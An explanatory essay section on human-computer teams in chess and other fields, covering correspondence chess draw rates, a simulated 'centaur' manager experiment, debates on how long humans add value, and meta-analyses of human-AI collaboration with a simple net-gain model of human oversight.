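### Correspondence chess

If people need time to improve on an engine's moves, they should keep adding strength longest in correspondence chess. In the 32nd world championship final, for example, players had 50 days for every ten moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, so its finals are contests between human-computer teams. The table gives the share of games drawn in some of these finals. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league.

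| Final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–2008 | 69% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The small drop in the 32nd final is misleading. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* reports that one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. The other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games with one another. Jon Edwards won the title on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws.

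Edwards had powerful computers but denies that he won because of them. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he says his new opening ideas and long-term plans were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines still fall short at planning far ahead in positions where the pawns hardly move.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives examples from his games. In an older game, an opening book and the engines of the time recommended castling, which led to an ending that White could not win despite having an extra pawn. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. In the 2020 final, against Sergey Osipov, he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to make Osipov advance one pawn. He believed he could force it to advance again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough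 for a draw under the rules. He tried another plan, but the game was still drawn.

Edwards admits that one of his two wins in that final came from a clerical error. He writes that neural-network engines had changed everything within about two years, and that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win.

Nearly all the games in the next world championship final were drawn. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten of which resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, during the event. The ten players who won those games had drawn all their others, so they shared the title. The ICCF wanted 17 players for the following final but found only 15 who were qualified and willing to play.

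Draws are also a problem in the qualifying events. In Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum discussion, Uri Blass points to a qualifier in which all but one game had ended in a draw, although the organisers needed both a winner and a runner-up.

When people stopped adding strength therefore depends on the time allowed. At about 90 minutes a game, the best teams probably had a modest lead until 2008, and any lead in 2014 was doubtful. In correspondence chess, people could still cite wins based on their own ideas in the years before neural networks, but by the final that began in 2022, nobody could win a game by playing better.

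### Why draws hide a person's contribution

The draws do not prove that people add nothing. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as saying experts agreed that proper play by both sides should end in a draw. *The future of chess* notes that nobody has proved this, but the results of strong engines and teams fit it. If it is true, a player can win only when the opponent makes a losing mistake.

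Noughts and crosses has the same problem, because two people who both know how to avoid losing will draw every game, even if one is a much better mathematician.

Suppose a person's help halves the rate at which an engine makes losing mistakes, from one game in 50 to one in 100. This is a large improvement, but if the team plays the unaided engine 100 times, it can expect about two wins, one loss and 97 draws. That is a score of 50.5 per cent, a lead of only three or four rating points. It would take about 1,200 games to distinguish this lead from luck with reasonable confidence, but a correspondence final has only 136 games and takes two or three years.

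It is also hard to tell from correspondence finals how much the players add, because every player uses an engine and no engine plays alone. If the players all added a lot, or all copied Stockfish, they would be about equally strong and would mostly draw. Uski thinks they copied it in the 33rd final, which he describes as 17 copies of Stockfish playing one another. Blass thinks the players check their moves with Stockfish but sometimes choose a different move that it rates as equally safe.

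A better test would start from positions where one side is already worse off, so that fewer games end in draws. The team and the unaided engine would play each position twice, once from each side, using the same engine and hardware. This would show whether a person helps in difficult positions, though the result might not apply to ordinary games.

### Programs that choose between players

Cowen eventually concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a chess team, as Kling quotes him in *Computers win the race*. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, Cowen wrote that the choice between engines matters again because Stockfish and AlphaZero work on quite different principles, but that a program now makes that choice.

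His evidence was a research system Tom Zahavy and his colleagues built from AlphaZero. It combined up to ten programs trained to follow different strategies, and could switch to another when one failed. The system played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose that ordinary engines handle poorly. This shows a program can do part of the job people did in freestyle chess, but Zahavy's team did not compare it with a person doing the same job.

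*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) studied this choice more closely with a simulated team. The team paired Maia-1900, the engine that imitates good amateurs, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Neither engine searched ahead. If both recommended the same move, the team played it, and if they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The opponent was a weakened version of Stockfish.

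The researchers compared several managers. One was a stronger version of Stockfish, which scored the two recommended moves and chose the better one. Another was a neural network that had no chess knowledge at the start and saw only the position, without the recommended moves. It learned in this way:

1. The team played games, and the researchers recorded every position in which Maia and Leela disagreed.
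2. They played on from each of these positions twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager in charge of the rest of the game.
3. They used the results to train the next version of the manager to predict which member to trust.

The last kind of manager, called an oracle, could simulate how the team members and the opponent would continue. No real manager could do this during a game, but the oracle's results give an idea of how much the team could gain from better choices. The table shows results from 1,000 games for each player or team, with Maia and Leela almost equally strong. The last column shows the scores converted to rating points with the Elo formula.

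| Player or team | Score | Difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% | −36 |
| Maia alone | 40.0% | 0 |
| Team managed by Stockfish, shallow search | 47.8% | +55 |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result | 50.1% | +71 |
| Team managed by the trained network | 54.4% | +101 |
| Team managed by the oracle | 79.9% | +311 |

The trained network did better than Stockfish as a manager, although it had far less chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that Stockfish judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. It might choose a sacrifice that wins with perfect play afterwards, even if Maia and Leela couldn't follow it up. The network had learned what these two players could do.

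The gains shrank as Leela's advantage over Maia grew. The researchers tried three increasingly unequal teams, each against a stronger opponent. Both the trained network and Stockfish improved on Leela alone in the least unequal team, but neither did in the other two. The oracle still found large gains, though it rarely took Maia's advice. A much weaker player could still contribute a few very important moves, but the managers could not identify them.

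No person took part in the experiment. A network imitated the human player, and another program did the choosing. The result therefore shows that different kinds of player can complement each other, but not that one of them has to be human. It is also weak evidence about the best possible play. Stockfish at its deepest setting would have scored 94.2 per cent against the same opponent if it had played its own moves, far more than any of the teams did.

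### Which human skills counted

Shoresh and Loewenstein also discuss a 2022 study in which Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them. Krakowski and his colleagues concluded that success in freestyle chess depends on skills other than chess knowledge, and speculated that these were technical, such as analysing data or configuring the engine.

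This fits the history of the freestyle series, in which amateurs often beat grandmasters. But everyone in the comparison played tournament chess, so the comparison can't show how someone who barely knew the rules would do. Shoresh and Loewenstein think such a person would probably fail. They found that their trained manager had learned some chess, since it attended more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. That is weak evidence about people, though it fits Dagh Nielsen's 2007 win, which came from knowing both chess and Rybka's weaknesses.

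### How long people stay useful

Kasparov concluded from the first freestyle tournament that a good process for working with machines matters more than the strength of either partner. If so, people might stay useful however strong the machines became, as long as they improved the process. Cowen partly shared this hope in 2013. He reported that the advantage of human-machine teams was fading in chess, but he expected people to add insight for a long time by noticing where programs disagree.

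Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought this was irresponsible. In a 2018 comment reproduced in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), he argued that engines would obviously keep improving and that the human partner would soon become a liability. He reckoned that teams were best for barely ten years in chess and at most a year in Go. The Go period fell between AlphaGo's 2016 match with Lee Sedol, in which it lost one game through a misjudgment that a top player might have spotted, and its much stronger successors in 2017.

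Arnold Kling similarly argues that computers improve much faster than people, so a computer that has almost caught up with people at some task will probably soon be far ahead. The period in which both contribute should then be short, because it lasts only while the computer has weaknesses that people can recognise.

The chess results support Gwern's view of how long this period lasts, at least for games of an hour or two, but they give less support to his view of what happens afterwards. A person who has to move quickly can easily become a liability, as the wrong moves entered in 2014 show. In correspondence chess, people have days to check for such errors, and most players in the recent finals did not lose a game.

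He was also too quick to rule out any human contribution in Go. Amateurs can still see that a large ring of KataGo's stones is in danger when KataGo rates its position as winning. Someone watching its games could save it from that attack, although this would help only against opponents who know the attack.

A reader called norswap objected that one can't generalise so easily from games with limited options and complete information to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from the same games when they liked the conclusion. This is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if chess is too unlike other work, it can't show whether people will remain useful there. The economist Jason Collins, in *A New Useless Class?*, likewise calls extrapolating from freestyle chess overly simplistic.

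The most important difference between chess and other work is probably that a chess engine has the same information about the board as its human partner. A doctor may notice that a patient is limping, or know that the patient tends to play down pain, when neither fact is in the records a program receives. In many jobs people also have to decide what the goal is, whereas the rules of chess set it in advance. Edwards nevertheless sees chess as an early warning, and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and others to find their professions under stress within a decade.

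### Teams outside chess

The best general evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

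People and an AI system together tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The people judging reviews were hardly better than guessing, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI system.

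The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost on average when they had to make decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and did significantly better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. But only about a tenth of the results involved creating something, and the average gain there was uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them used much weaker systems than today's. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested language models from 2024 with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models named one in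 fewer than 35 per cent of cases, and did no better than people using other sources of their choice.

This was a harsher test than most because the participants had no medical training and had to describe the problem to the model in their own words. When the model worked alone, it received all the relevant facts at once, but with a real patient someone would have to supply them. The experiment shows that a model can be much less effective when it relies on people to pass on information, and that its score when working alone is a poor guide to how well it will work with a person. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information.

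### When adding a person helps

The results in chess and elsewhere fit a simple calculation. When a person can overrule a machine:

net gain = machine's mistakes that the person corrects − right answers that the person spoils

Suppose a machine gets 90 out of 100 cases right. A person who checks its work corrects four of the ten mistakes but wrongly overrules it in two of the 90 cases it got right. Together they get 92 right, so the person helps.

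Now suppose a new version of the machine gets 98 right, and the person is as good as before. The person still corrects 40 per cent of its mistakes, but there are only two, so this adds 0.8 right answers on average. The person also spoils right answers at the same rate as before, which now loses 2.2. Together they get 96.6 right, fewer than the machine alone. At these rates, the person stops helping once the machine is right about 95 per cent of the time.

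A person is therefore most likely to add something if the machine still makes a fair number of mistakes and the person can spot them. This is easiest when the person is better than the machine at some recognisable part of the task, as Nielsen was with certain endings, or has information that the machine lacks. It also helps if the person has time to check the machine's suggestions and can do so reliably without working out the whole answer. Overall skill at the task is a less reliable guide, since Naroditsky was a grandmaster and still could not tell when to trust Rybka.

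The person can also stop being useful without anyone noticing. Cowen imagined someone who spends thirteen years helping a program read medical scans, adding a little less each year until they add nothing. In the example above, the person checking the better machine still catches a mistake in about one of every 125 cases, and may remember those catches better than the right answers they changed to wrong ones. Their employer could find out whether they still help only by letting the machine handle some cases alone and comparing the results.
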